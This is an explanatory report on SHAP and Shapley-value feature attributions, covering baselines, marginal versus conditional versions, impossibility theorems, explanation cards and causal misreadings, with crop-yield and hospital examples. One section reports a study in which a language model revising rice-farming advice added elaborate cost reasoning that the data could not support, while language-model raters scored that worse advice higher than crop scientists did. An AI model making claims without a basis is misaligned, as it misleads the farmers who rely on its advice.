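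For this reason developers usually compare a case with a set of real cases, called the background, rather than with one reference case. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) proves that, for the version of SHAP that ignores links between known and absent inputs, this gives the same result as calculating the contributions against each background case and averaging them. If half the background patients have normal readings and half have low blood pressure but otherwise normal readings, the baseline is 12.5 per cent. Lactate then gets 25 points and blood pressure 7.5, so lactate's share is 77 per cent.

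The background data may still differ from the population that readers of the chart have in mind. The 53 per cent baseline in the heart-disease example comes from a dataset in which heart disease is very common. A family doctor would misread every bar if they took "average" to mean their own average patient.

The background also introduces chance, because software often draws it as a random sample of past cases. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, redrew 100 background cases five times while keeping the model and the case being explained fixed. With a neural network trained on 45,000 credit records, the top-ranked input differed in 43 per cent of comparisons between two runs. Some of this variation may come from SHAP's random sampling of input combinations, which the experiment did not fully control. With the same type of network on a small diabetes dataset,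 the usual top input ranked first in about 96 per cent of runs. On small datasets, retraining the model generally changed the explanations more than redrawing the background did.

### What stands in for an absent input?

After choosing a background, developers must decide whether the known inputs should affect the values that replace the missing ones. Marginal SHAP takes the replacement values from any background case, regardless of the known inputs. Conditional SHAP takes them only from cases that resemble this one on the known inputs.

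The two versions differ when inputs are related. For example, a model might forecast 3 tonnes per hectare in dry seasons and 5 in wet ones, without using temperature. Half of all seasons are dry, 80 per cent of hot seasons are dry, and 80 per cent of mild seasons are wet. This season is hot and dry, so the forecast is 3 tonnes, one tonne below the baseline of 4.

In the marginal version, rain contributes −1 and temperature contributes nothing. In the conditional version, someone who knows only that the season is hot also expects it to be dry, and so expects a forecast of 3.4. Temperature therefore contributes −0.6 if it is added before rain and zero if it is added after. The average is −0.3, so rain contributes the remaining −0.7. Rain accounts for 100 per cent of the gap in the marginal version and 70 per cent in the conditional version.

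The marginal version describes the model more directly, because an input that the model does not use always gets zero. But it can combine values that never occur together, such as a newborn's readings and an adult's weight. The model was not trained on such cases, so its predictions for them may be meaningless, yet they count towards the average.

The conditional version avoids running the model on impossible patients, but it gives credit to inputs that the model does not use, as Shapley effects can when researchers divide variance. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a model on records of 442 people with diabetes. The model used only three of the ten inputs, but the conditional version also gave contributions to the other seven. This would mislead anyone checking whether a model uses a forbidden input such as sex.

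The conditional version is also hard to calculate. If no other patient in the records shares any of this patient's exact values, any single reading identifies the patient. Whichever input comes first then gets the whole gap, so all the inputs end up with equal contributions. To prevent this, developers have to decide how similar another patient must be to count as a match, and that choice also affects the contributions.

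Readers cannot tell from the label "SHAP" which version produced a chart. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values conditionally, then suggested treating the inputs as independent to make the calculation easier, which gives the marginal version. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard and leaves out the marginal one. For tree models, however, the SHAP software now uses the marginal version by default if the developer supplies background data. Otherwise, it estimates the missing information from the number of training cases that followed each branch.

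*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight definitions of Shapley contributions, partly by showing them to fraud analysts. It sorts the definitions into three families, according to whether the stand-in values come from a chosen reference, from real data or from cases with a particular prediction. The table applies these categories to a patient whose blood pressure and heart rate are treated as absent.

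| Family | Definition | What stands in for the absent readings |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | Fixed baseline | One chosen value for each reading, such as zero or the average |
| Reference | Uniform | Any values within a set range, all equally likely |
| Real data | Marginal | Both readings from one randomly chosen patient |
| Real data | Joint-marginal | Each reading from a separately chosen patient |
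| Real data | Conditional | Readings from patients who resemble this one on the known inputs |
| Particular prediction | Search counterfactual | Readings from an altered case for which the model gives a chosen prediction |
| Particular prediction | Filtered conditional | Readings from patients whose predictions fall in a chosen range, such as low risk |

The table has seven definitions because the study tested the fixed baseline twice, once with zeros and once with averages. No definition was best on all the technical measures. The zero baseline ranked inputs differently from the definitions that use real data, so the choice of definition can change which reason appears at the top of a chart.

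### Probability, log-odds or an alert

Many risk models add up the evidence as log-odds and convert the total to a probability at the end. Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. A risk of 50 per cent has log-odds of 0, and a risk of 10 per cent has log-odds of about −2.2.

Converting log-odds to probability stretches the middle of the scale and squeezes the ends. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises a 50 per cent risk to 73 per cent, but a 1 per cent risk to only 2.7 per cent. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) describes a prediction that rests on two overlapping clues. Removing one can lower the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8, a large loss of evidence. The probability falls only from 98.9 to 94.3 per cent, so a chart in probabilities would make the clue look unimportant.

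Developers can also explain the final decision, such as whether an alert goes off. For the patient with high lactate and low blood pressure, measured from normal readings, the shares are:

| What the chart explains | Lactate | Blood pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Risk as a probability | 57% | 43% |
| Risk in log-odds | 59% | 41% |
| An alert that goes off above 40% risk | 50% | 50% |
| An alert that goes off above 18% risk | 100% | 0% |

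Switching to log-odds barely changes how the credit is split here, but changing the alert threshold changes it a lot. At a threshold of 40 per cent, neither abnormal reading is enough to trigger the alert alone, so the two share the credit equally. At 18 per cent, high lactate alone is enough and low blood pressure alone is not, so lactate gets all the credit.

The scale can matter even for an input with an average value. Suppose a model uses only lactate, and the background is two patients with log-odds of −4 and 0, or risks of 1.8 and 50 per cent. A new patient has log-odds of −2, halfway between them, so lactate contributes nothing in log-odds. But the new patient's risk is 11.9 per cent and the average background risk is 25.9 per cent, so in probabilities lactate lowers the risk by 14 percentage points. In *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, Kumar and Chandran (2021) analysed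 models with two independent inputs whose effects add up before the conversion to a probability. They found that the sign of a contribution and which input ranks first can depend on whether the contributions are calculated for log-odds, a probability or a yes-or-no decision.

Whether contributions are measured in log-odds or probabilities often depends on the software's default settings. According to the SHAP documentation, charts for classifiers built with XGBoost and LightGBM, two popular programs for tree models, use log-odds by default, while those for scikit-learn's random forests use probabilities. A hospital that replaced an XGBoost model with a random forest could change the units of its charts without meaning to.

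### From single predictions to a global importance chart

The importance scores in bar charts that rank a model's inputs are usually averages of these contributions, with the minus signs removed. LMU's *Global SHAP methods*, a set of university lecture slides, gives the formula:

importance of input j = (1/m) Σ |φⱼ|

The sum runs over m cases. The signs must be removed because the positive and negative contributions of an important input could otherwise cancel out. Without the signs, the chart cannot show whether more rain raises or lowers the forecast.

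These scores differ from variance shares, even when a chart shows them as percentages. In the earlier example, yield equals 2 × water + nitrogen, and both inputs vary equally. Water's contributions are typically twice the size of nitrogen's, so water gets 67 per cent of the total importance if the inputs follow the same bell-shaped distribution. But variance is based on squared distances from the average, so water's variance share is 80 per cent.

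Rare but large effects widen the difference. Suppose one input raises the risk by 50 points in one patient out of 100, while another moves every patient's risk up or down by one point. When effects are measured from the average of all 100 patients, both inputs have an importance score of about 1 point. Yet if they vary independently, the first input accounts for 96 per cent of the variance. *Summarize with Caution* (2022) warns against relying on averages alone, especially in checks for fairness, and compares the usual ranking with rankings that add other summary statistics. A clinician who saw only the global chart could not tell that one of these inputs is decisive for a few patients.

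Conversely, an input that adds the same amount to every forecast on the chart gets a high importance score but has no variance share. The crop year, which dominated the importance scores of the Brazilian soybean model, comes close to this. It could raise nearly all the forecasts by a large amount while explaining little of the difference between municipalities.

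## What do the contributions show about the model?

Once developers have chosen a baseline, a scale and a way to replace absent inputs, SHAP contributions are an exact account of one prediction. But people who see them often want to know what the model would predict for a slightly different patient or field, which the contributions don't show.

For an additive model, the contributions answer that question too. In the earlier example, where yield equals 2 × water + nitrogen, water's contribution is twice the difference between this field's water and the average, whatever the nitrogen level. One more unit of water raises water's contribution by two, leaves nitrogen's unchanged and raises the forecast by two. In general, if a model is a sum of separate terms fⱼ, one for each input, the contribution of input j is

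φⱼ = fⱼ(xⱼ) − average of fⱼ over the background

A plot of an input's contributions across many cases therefore traces the model's term for that input, even if the term is a curve.

When inputs interact, an input's contribution can differ from how much the prediction would change if that input changed. In the hospital example, lactate contributed 20 percentage points to the patient's predicted risk, but replacing the high reading with a normal one would lower that risk by 30 points, from 45 to 15 per cent.

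### Three ways to misread a contribution for age

In their paper on reading instructions for contribution charts, Günther and colleagues describe a doctor who uses a model to predict heart disease. The doctor wants to know whether to trust the prediction, which is a question about the model, not about the causes of heart disease. The model classifies a patient as sick if the score is above zero. For a 43-year-old patient, age contributes −0.22 to the score. The doctor might draw any of three conclusions from this, but each holds only if something is true of the model that the chart does not show.

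| What the doctor might conclude | What the model must be like |
|---|---|
| Similar patients of about this age have a similar contribution for age. | Stable: its predictions change little between similar patients. |
| This patient's predicted risk would be higher at 53. | Additive, or nearly so for patients like this one. |
| Predicted risk rises with age. | Additive, or nearly so for the patients in question. |

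Stability matters because the contributions and the baseline add up to the prediction. If two similar patients get very different predictions, at least some of their contributions must differ too. The doctor in the example happens to be right about similar patients, since most patients aged about 43 have age contributions between −0.3 and −0.1. The researchers also trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and let its trees grow to any depth. They then plotted the age contributions of the 50 patients most similar to one patient. Even among those of nearly the same age, age raised the score for some and lowered it for others. A doctor who sees only one patient's chart cannot tell whether similar patients have similar contributions.

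The doctor can look at many patients at once with a dependence plot, which shows an input's contribution against its value. In the doctor's plot, the contributions rise with age, from −0.22 for the 43-year-old to zero for a 53-year-old. This rise does not show that the 43-year-old's risk would be higher at 53. When the researchers varied only the age of a patient in a part of the data where the plot rises and ran the same model again, the prediction fell.

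This can happen because a change in age can also change the contributions of the other inputs, which the age plot doesn't show. The researchers give the example of angina during exercise, a type of chest pain. Its contribution ranged from 0.3 to 0.5 among similar patients who had it, so the contribution must depend on other inputs, possibly including age.

A small invented model shows the arithmetic. Half the patients are older, and one in five has angina, in both age groups. Without angina, the model predicts a risk of 5 per cent for younger patients and 35 per cent for older ones. With angina, it predicts 50 per cent for younger patients and 40 per cent for older ones. These are the marginal SHAP contributions, in percentage points, for patients with angina:

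| Patient with angina | Baseline | Age | Angina | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 25% | −3 | +28 | 50% |
| Older | 25% | +3 | +12 | 40% |

Of the two patients with angina, the older has an age contribution 6 points higher but an angina contribution 16 points lower, so the predicted risk is 10 points lower. Among patients without angina, age's contribution rises from −13 to +13. The age plot therefore shows age's contribution rising with age in both groups, although the model predicts a lower risk for older patients with angina than for younger ones.

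### What the impossibility theorems prove

Even when a model has only one input, a contribution does not show which way the prediction would move if that input changed. Suppose a yield forecast depends only on rain. It rises with rainfall up to 500 millimetres, then falls because the soil becomes waterlogged. A field with 600 millimetres has a forecast of 4 tonnes per hectare, and the average forecast is 3.5. Rain's contribution is +0.5 tonnes, yet more rain would lower the forecast. Where the forecast equals the average, rain contributes nothing, but a little more rain could still change the forecast considerably.

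Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a general version of this. Their theorem covers every attribution method with two properties: the contributions add up to the gap from the baseline, and in an additive model each input's contribution depends only on its own term. SHAP has both. The theorem also makes two assumptions:

- The input can take a continuous range of values around the case in question, and some of the background cases lie outside the range that the user is asking about.
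- The type of model is flexible enough to behave in any given way inside that range and to follow simple straight-line segments outside it. Neural networks of moderate size can do this.

Under these assumptions, a model can combine any contribution with any behaviour near the case. SHAP compares the case with background cases that may be far from it, so changing the model's predictions for those cases can change the contribution without changing the predictions near the case. Someone who knows only the contribution is therefore not guaranteed to do better than a coin toss at predicting whether a little more rain would raise or lower the forecast.

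A guarantee has to hold even for the worst possible model, and contributions might be more reliable for real ones. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets. They used the contributions to guess whether raising an input would increase the output and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all, then checked the guesses by varying the input. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. LIME and simple slope calculations did much better on some of the tables of data, but not on images. The results show that the problem occurs in ordinary trained networks as well as in specially constructed ones, but they do not give an error rate for farm or hospital models, because none of the datasets concerned crop yields or patients' risks.

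In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask whether an explanation gives the user any information about the model's other predictions. They start with all the models that the user considers possible and that give the known prediction for the case being explained. They then keep only the models that would also produce the same explanation. The explanation is informative if the remaining models can produce fewer patterns of predictions on a random sample of other cases than the original group could.

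By this definition, SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. A patient's contributions depend only on the average prediction and on the model's predictions for cases that share at least one exact value with the patient. A deep enough tree can put each of the other patients in the sample in a separate tiny region that contains no such cases. It can then give those other patients any predictions without changing this patient's contributions.

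The result also holds for additive models built from such trees, even though SHAP recovers the terms of an additive model exactly. A patient's contribution for age gives the value of the age term only at that patient's age. If the term can jump freely, we can't infer its value at 44 from its value at 43. The same problem remains with contributions for any finite number of patients, because the term can still jump between their ages.

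The theorem about trees assumes that all inputs are continuous, so that two patients almost never share an exact value. It does not strictly cover hospital records, where many patients share values such as sex and age in years. It also concerns only what a user can rule out with certainty. A doctor with good reason to think that a model is fairly smooth might still draw probable conclusions, which Günther and colleagues' 2025 paper leaves to future research. The paper also accepts that contributions can be a useful rough guide for exploring data or finding errors in a program, where an occasional wrong conclusion does little harm.

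Restricting the model can make contributions informative. A decision tree with at most three yes-or-no questions on any path can give only eight different predictions, so a contribution constrains what the tree can predict for other cases. But the user has to know about the restriction, because the contribution looks the same without it.

Developers could also supply more information with the contributions. Suppose a patient's predicted risk is 45 per cent, the model has ten inputs, and the developer has established that none of the ten contributions changes by more than one percentage point within a stated group of similar patients. The prediction for anyone in that group must then lie between 35 and 55 per cent. The doctor could not draw even this modest conclusion from the contributions alone.

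### How an explanation card works

Günther and colleagues propose putting this kind of information on an explanation card, and their heart disease example is meant for a doctor. The card starts with the model's prediction that the patient is sick, based on a score of 0.565. According to the card, a higher positive score means greater certainty.

Next, the card defines the local region, which is the range of patients that the rest of the card applies to. The software finds the 50 patients most similar to this one and reports the range of each input among them. In the example, they are men aged 29 to 62 with a resting blood pressure of 112 to 160 and a cholesterol level of 157 to 325. The card does at least state these ranges, but they are very broad, and a doctor who assumed that the card compared the patient only with close matches would be mistaken.

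The card then has a dependence plot for each input. The age plot shows the 50 similar patients as blue dots and the patient in question as a red dot. A blue line summarises how the contribution changes with age. So far this is close to an ordinary dependence plot, with the same risk of misreading.

The important addition is a pair of dotted lines that form an envelope around the plot. For each patient in the region, the software varies only age across the region's range and records how the model's prediction changes. It then shifts each resulting curve up or down to pass through that patient's dot. The dotted lines mark the highest and lowest of these curves at each age.

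If the envelope is narrow, the model's predictions for all these patients change with age roughly as the plot suggests. The doctor can then tell roughly whether a higher age would raise or lower the predicted risk, but only within the region. If the envelope is wide, the plot does not show how the prediction depends on age.

In the invented angina model, the dots rise from the younger to the older patients. But the curve falls by 10 points for a younger patient with angina and rises by 30 for one without it. The envelope is 30 points wide at both ages, wider than the whole spread of the dots, so the card would show the problem.

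The same boosted-tree model, which adds up 100 shallow trees, produced a narrow envelope for age around one patient and a wide one around another. A hospital therefore cannot check the charts once and declare them safe for every patient. The random forest with unlimited depth produced a very wide envelope in one example. The paper sets no maximum acceptable width, so the doctor or developer has to decide how large an error is acceptable.

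Developers can also check how close a model is to additive within a region by fitting a curve to each input's contributions and measuring how far the dots scatter around it. If there are d inputs and the average variance around the curve is at most ε for each, an additive model can match the original with a mean squared error of at most d²ε. With ten inputs and a typical scatter of one percentage point for each, this guarantees a typical error of no more than 10 points. The true error may be much smaller, but small scatter in every plot is weaker evidence that the model is nearly additive than it appears.

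Günther and colleagues argue that cards could also help companies comply with the European Union's AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for their users to interpret the output. The requirement takes effect in December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and in August 2028 for those built into certain regulated products. The researchers have not tested the SHAP card with users, so it is still unknown whether it prevents misreadings. They concede that it is more technical than the card they designed for loan applicants, and they hope others will develop simpler versions.

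### Would another method or another model give the same numbers?

Different methods can give conflicting explanations of the same prediction, which researchers call the "disagreement problem". Some conflicts arise because the methods measure different things. For the field with 600 millimetres of rain, SHAP gives rain a positive contribution because the forecast is above average. If LIME uses only small changes around 600 millimetres, it gives rain a negative weight because more rain would lower the forecast. Both are right, but a farmer who saw two charts labelled "effect of rain" would reasonably think one was wrong.

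Explanations can also change when developers retrain a model. Hwang and colleagues found that, on small datasets, retraining usually changes explanations more than drawing a new sample of background cases does. One reason is that inputs can overlap, like the two soil-moisture sensors in the earlier example. Two training runs may produce equally accurate models, one relying mainly on the first sensor and the other mainly on the second.

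*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of inputs can be faithful, stable and complete in this situation. A faithful ranking puts the first sensor on top for one model and the second on top for the other. A complete ranking has to place one sensor above the other, and a stable ranking has to keep the same order for both models, so a ranking that is complete and stable is unfaithful to one of the models.

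The paper's remedy is to average the contributions over many retrained models, which evens out the contributions of the two sensors. The variance of the averages is inversely proportional to the number of models, so using four times as many models halves their typical fluctuation. The ranking then no longer separates inputs that carry the same information. For a farmer this may be an improvement, since "soil moisture matters" is more useful than an arbitrary preference for one sensor. But an average over many models does not describe any one of them, so it is less suitable for someone checking the particular model that a hospital uses.

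A contribution also has statistical uncertainty, which an ordinary chart does not show. *Making shapley values useful for scientific inference*, a news item from the German research centre RC Trust, makes this point about SHAP values in general. Some of the uncertainty can come from sampling input combinations. The rest comes from the training data, because a different group of patients would have produced a somewhat different model. Many methods for calculating intervals around contributions treat the model as fixed and ignore the second source, so their intervals are too narrow for anyone who wants to generalise beyond that model.

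*Discovery and inference beyond linearity for epidemiological data* (Spadaccini, Fokkema and van de Wiel, 2025) introduces RuleSHAP, a method that accounts for the uncertainty from fitting the model. It builds its own prediction model, which adds up straight-line effects and many if-then rules taken from decision trees. A rule might apply only to women over 52. A statistical procedure shrinks unnecessary terms towards zero and generates thousands of versions of the model that are plausible given the data. The software calculates each person's contributions for every version, and the spread of the results gives a 95 per cent interval for each contribution.

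Rules look more reliable than they are if the software tests them on the same data it used to find them. RuleSHAP therefore finds its rules in trees trained on simulated outcomes, with new random noise for each tree.

Spadaccini and colleagues trained RuleSHAP on data from 10,000 people in a Dutch health study to predict blood pressure and cholesterol. They added four inputs that consisted only of random numbers, and all four correctly received contributions close to zero, with intervals that included zero. In simulations where chance made up about 80 per cent of the variation in outcomes, RuleSHAP gave random inputs contributions whose intervals excluded zero less often than two rival methods did. It was also the best at detecting inputs that did matter.

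With small samples, however, RuleSHAP missed an input whose effect was purely curved. The rival methods recovered more of that effect, but they also found effects for the random inputs. An input may therefore matter even if its interval includes zero, especially when there are few data. An interval that excludes zero is also not evidence enough that the input causes the outcome. In the Dutch data, smoking was associated with lower blood pressure, possibly because of errors in measuring smokers' blood pressure.

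RuleSHAP also has practical limits. On a computing cluster, fitting one model took about six hours with 1,000 people and almost five days with 5,000, although the researchers used more simulation steps than most applications would need. RuleSHAP is also a separate model, so it cannot add intervals to the contributions of a risk score that a hospital already uses.

Stable results can be easier to get for a whole population. In *Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values*, Williamson and Feng (2020) calculated confidence intervals for how much each input helps to predict an outcome across a population. When they applied the method to deaths in hospital, different machine-learning algorithms gave similar estimates. Such estimates can help researchers decide which measurements to collect, but they do not show how certain the contributions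 are for an individual patient.

All of this assumes that the developer is honest, and developers who are not can manipulate explanations to hide how a model works.

### What clinicians make of conflicting explanations

Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units. The clinicians saw a prototype that predicts up to eight hours ahead when a patient's vital signs will set off a hospital's early-warning system. For each alert, the screen listed the three main factors according to each of two explanation methods.

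For one patient, the first method's top factor was the vital sign that later triggered the alarm, but the second method did not list that vital sign. For another patient, both methods listed it but ranked it differently. The researchers treated a match with the triggering vital sign as a sign that the explanation was correct. This is a sensible test of whether an explanation is clinically useful, but not of whether it describes the model, because if the model had relied on other inputs, an accurate explanation would have listed those.

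The disagreements did not trouble the clinicians much, as long as the alert was accurate. Six of the 14 said they would trust accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. A senior nurse would take an alert seriously "even if the explanation's not that great", because it was up to the staff to find out what was wrong with the patient. Three participants said different explanations could lead to the same clinical decision. Twelve said an explanation should prompt them to review the patient and consider the wider circumstances.

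Used in this way, the list of factors suggests where to look first, and the examination of the patient does not depend on it, so a poor list may waste little more than time. But three participants said that ambiguous factors could cause confusion, and a senior doctor said that information out of context was "sufficient to make me less certain". Seven preferred explanations that fitted their own way of thinking, which is understandable but could lead a clinician to choose the more familiar of two explanations even if the other describes the model better.

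Rahman and colleagues used only correct predictions, so the study cannot show how clinicians would respond when an alert is wrong. They did this so that participants would not dismiss a good prediction because of an imperfect explanation. But staff at the bedside do not know in advance which alerts are correct, so they cannot apply the rule that "disagreement doesn't matter if the alert is accurate". The study also recorded opinions about two on-screen scenarios, not decisions about patients. Six participants wanted the tool to show how certain its predictions were and whether they might be biased, and one doctor asked for "shades of confidence" instead of a score alone.

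## Does a large contribution tell a farmer or clinician what to change?

An explanation card shows how a prediction changes when the software alters one input and reruns the model. A farmer who starts a pump or a doctor who gives a drug changes the actual field or patient, which may respond quite differently from the prediction.

### Irrigation that seems to lower yields

Suppose half the fields in a district are dry and half are wet. Dry fields yield 3.0 tonnes per hectare without irrigation and 4.0 with it. Wet fields yield 5.0 without irrigation. Farmers irrigate all the dry fields and none of the wet ones. A model whose only input is irrigation will forecast 4.0 tonnes for irrigated fields and 5.0 for the rest, and both forecasts will be right. The average forecast is 4.5, so irrigation contributes −0.5 tonnes to the forecast for an irrigated field.

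That contribution is correct, but a farmer who took it as advice and turned off the pump would leave the field dry and lower its yield from 4.0 to 3.0 tonnes per hectare. Changing only the field's entry to "not irrigated" raises the forecast from 4.0 to 5.0, because the model then treats the field like the wet ones. Statisticians call the pattern in the records an association and the result of turning off the pump the effect of an intervention.

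The terminology makes the difference easy to miss. Marginal SHAP is also called "interventional" SHAP, and Sarpong and Commey use both names in their survey. But the intervention only feeds altered numbers to the model, so interventional SHAP also gives −0.5 in this example.

Adding soil dryness as a second input would not help as long as every dry field has irrigation, because the records would contain no example of a dry field without it. If some farmers had no pumps, researchers could compare dry fields with and without irrigation and find the gain of one tonne. Georgiades and Varnava (2026), in *CAS*, list the assumptions that such a comparison needs. For irrigation, they amount to the following:

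| Assumption | What it means for irrigation |
|---|---|
| The intervention is clear | "Irrigation" means a stated amount of water at stated times. |
| There are no hidden differences | Among equally dry fields, the irrigated ones do not also have better soil or management that the records leave out. |
| The groups overlap | Some dry fields have irrigation and some do not. |
| Spillovers are absent or accounted for | Watering one field does not dry out the next, or the analysis allows for it. |

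An input can also have a large effect but a small contribution. If a model uses both irrigation and soil moisture, soil moisture may provide nearly all the information about how irrigation affects the crop. Irrigation then gets almost no contribution, even though the farmer controls it. Conversely, the number of trailers needed to carry the harvest would predict the yield very well, but hiring more trailers would not increase it.

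Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *FADO*, compared SHAP's scores with true effects in thousands of simulated datasets, where they knew how the average outcome would change if someone set an input high instead of low. Across eight kinds of data, the correlation between the scores and the true effects ranged from 0.34 to 0.64. The plain correlation between each input and the outcome did at least as well in all eight. Lundberg and Lee did not design SHAP to estimate effects, so these results are not a criticism of the method, but they do show that its scores would be unreliable as advice on what to change. Because the data were simulated, the results could be better or worse for real farms and hospitals.

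### Why asthma seemed to protect pneumonia patients

In the mid-1990s, researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One of their systems produced readable rules, including one that predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* adds that people with asthma probably notice breathing trouble sooner and get to a doctor faster.

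The pattern was real, and a model that predicts deaths under existing care should use it. But the project's purpose was to decide who needed a hospital bed, and a patient with asthma who was sent home because of a low score would lose the treatment that made the score low. Asthma is dangerous but looked protective in the pneumonia records because it led to treatment, whereas helpful watering looks harmful in the irrigation example because it goes to the fields that need it.

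The project's neural networks were its most accurate models, but the researchers chose a simpler statistical model for use with patients. They knew how to correct the asthma problem in a neural network, but they worried that it might contain similar patterns they could not see, such as one that made pregnancy look protective. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a readable model, additive except for ten interactions between pairs of inputs, on one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients. Asthma still appeared to lower the risk of death, and so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Caruana's team suspects that those patients also received earlier or more aggressive care.

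The asthma example is a good argument for letting doctors see how a model uses each input, since a doctor who sees asthma lowering the risk of death will suspect a problem. Doctors are less likely to notice an error in the direction they expect. If the model had raised the risk for asthma by half as much as it should, the chart would have looked sensible. In an interview with the North Carolina Medical Journal, Caruana said that every model trained on medical data has learned "a half a dozen things which are wrong", meaning that they are true in the data but wrong for the model's intended use.

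Caruana and colleagues suggest deleting the asthma term or redrawing it by hand so that asthma raises the risk. Someone still has to judge how much to raise it, because the records contain few patients with asthma who went without intensive care. *Boosting the interpretability of clinical risk scores with intervention predictions* (2022) instead proposes showing the risk score alongside the treatments the patient is likely to receive. A score labelled "low risk, assuming intensive care" would at least warn the doctor not to send the patient home, although it would not give the risk of doing so.

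Doctors choosing whom to treat also need to know who would benefit, and those are not always the patients at highest risk. Georgiades and Varnava compared predicting an outcome with predicting a treatment's effect, using an experiment in Pennsylvania that offered unemployed people a bonus for finding work. Having exactly one dependent ranked 13th among the inputs for predicting how long people stayed unemployed, but second for predicting how much the bonus changed that. The second ranking is uncertain, because the estimated effect of the bonus on one typical participant varied widely when the researchers repeated the analysis with different random splits of the data.

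### Causal shares need not add up to 100 per cent

Even if researchers knew every causal effect, they could not always divide an outcome into separate shares. The patient with high lactate and low blood pressure had a predicted risk of 45 per cent. Suppose that both readings cause the risk and that doctors can return either one to normal.

| Reading returned to normal | Remaining risk | Share of the original risk averted |
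|---|---|---|
| Lactate | 15% | 67% |
| Blood pressure | 20% | 56% |
| Both | 10% | 78% |

Correcting both readings averts 78 per cent of the risk, but the shares averted by correcting each one alone add up to more than 120 per cent. The sum is larger because correcting either reading removes all 20 percentage points of risk that come from the interaction, so both shares count them in full. SHAP splits those points between the two readings, which understates the benefit of correcting one alone.

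A treatment that lowered the lactate without restoring oxygen to the tissues might do little for the patient. The 67 per cent would then be as misleading as irrigation's −0.5.

Shares can also add up to less than 100 per cent. If drought and hail would each have destroyed a crop alone, preventing only one saves nothing, so each has a share of zero, although preventing both would save the whole harvest.

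Epidemiologists have long dealt with this problem in whole populations by using the population attributable fraction, the proportion of cases that would not occur if a risk factor were absent. *Avoidable Portion of Tobacco-Attributable Acute Care Hospital Days and Its Cost* notes that these fractions can total more than 100 per cent, because a case of heart disease that results from smoking, inactivity and poor diet together counts towards all three. The paper describes this as an advantage because health services can choose where to intervene.

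It also means that subtracting the share of known causes from 100 per cent doesn't give the share of unknown causes, since a case that needs both a known and an unknown cause belongs to both groups. According to *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, some reports made this subtraction for breast cancer. They took a figure of about 25 per cent for the major risk factors to imply that the other 75 per cent was not understood.

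People who want a total of 100 per cent can give combinations of factors their own shares. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* does this with "causal pies", sets of factors that together are enough to cause a disease. A similar division of the patient's risk would assign 22 per cent to the background, 22 per cent to lactate alone, 11 per cent to blood pressure alone and 44 per cent to the combination. These shares add up to 100, apart from rounding, and show the doctor that the combination's 44 per cent would disappear if either reading were normal.

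### A SHAP chart becomes advice for rice farmers

The Japanese rice study in which a language model wrote recommendations shows how easily an association can turn into advice. Yamaguchi and colleagues had 66 field-years of records from 26 fields on one farm in Fukushima over three seasons, each with 37 inputs on soil, weather and field management. Their yield model reached an R² of 0.962 on the data used to fit it, but only 0.749 when they predicted each field-year from the others.

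The researchers acknowledge that this gap suggests overfitting. They calculated the SHAP contributions from the model fitted to all the data, so the chart may partly reflect chance patterns. Even 0.749 may be too high for a new farm or season, because the training data usually included the same field in another year and other fields in the same year.

The data are also a weak basis for causal claims. Twenty of the 37 inputs describe the weather, but the fields were close together and the data cover only three seasons, so the effect of a warm summer is hard to separate from anything else that was different that year. Timing ranked among the main influences on yield, but one timing input, days from transplanting until the grain heads emerge, depends partly on which of four varieties the farmer planted. If the farmer put manure mainly on poor fields, manure could get a negative contribution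 for the same reason as irrigation.

Yamaguchi and colleagues gave a picture of the chart and a list of the inputs to Claude Sonnet 4, a language model made by Anthropic, and asked for recommendations for farmers. In each of ten revisions, the language model wrote code for further analyses, received the results and rewrote its advice. By the end it had produced 93 figures. The raters scored all 11 versions in random order, without knowing which revision they were reading. These are the average scores over seven criteria, on a scale from 1 to 7:

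| Raters | First version | Best version | Last version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 crop scientists | 3.68 | 4.91 (third revision) | 2.64 |
| 14 language models | 4.78 | 6.21 (fourth revision) | 5.18 |

The language models rated the last version above the first, but the crop scientists rated it well below the first. The scientists' score for scientific credibility fell from a peak of 5.33 to 1.92. Someone who relied only on the language models' ratings would have thought that ten revisions had improved the advice.

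Attention to costs was one of the seven criteria. Between the first version and the last, the language models' average score for it rose from 2.79 to 6.71, and the scientists' score rose from 3.08 to 4.50. Yet the data contained no prices or costs, so the language model had no basis for its increasingly elaborate economic reasoning. Yamaguchi and colleagues recognise this as a serious weakness.

No farmers rated the advice, so the study does not show whether farmers would understand or follow it. Nobody tested the recommendations in a field to see whether yields improved. The study also did not include recommendations written without the SHAP chart, so the ratings do not show how much of the good advice came from the chart and how much from the language model's general knowledge of rice. Newer language models may well write better recommendations, but the same gaps in the data would remain.

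### Causal versions of Shapley values

Some researchers have tried to build causal knowledge into the contributions themselves. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, keep the averaging over orders but change what happens to the absent inputs. Their value for a set of known inputs S is

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]

Here f is the model, and "do" means that someone sets the known inputs to these values in the world, rather than observing them. Setting an input changes the absent inputs it affects, but not the ones that cause it.

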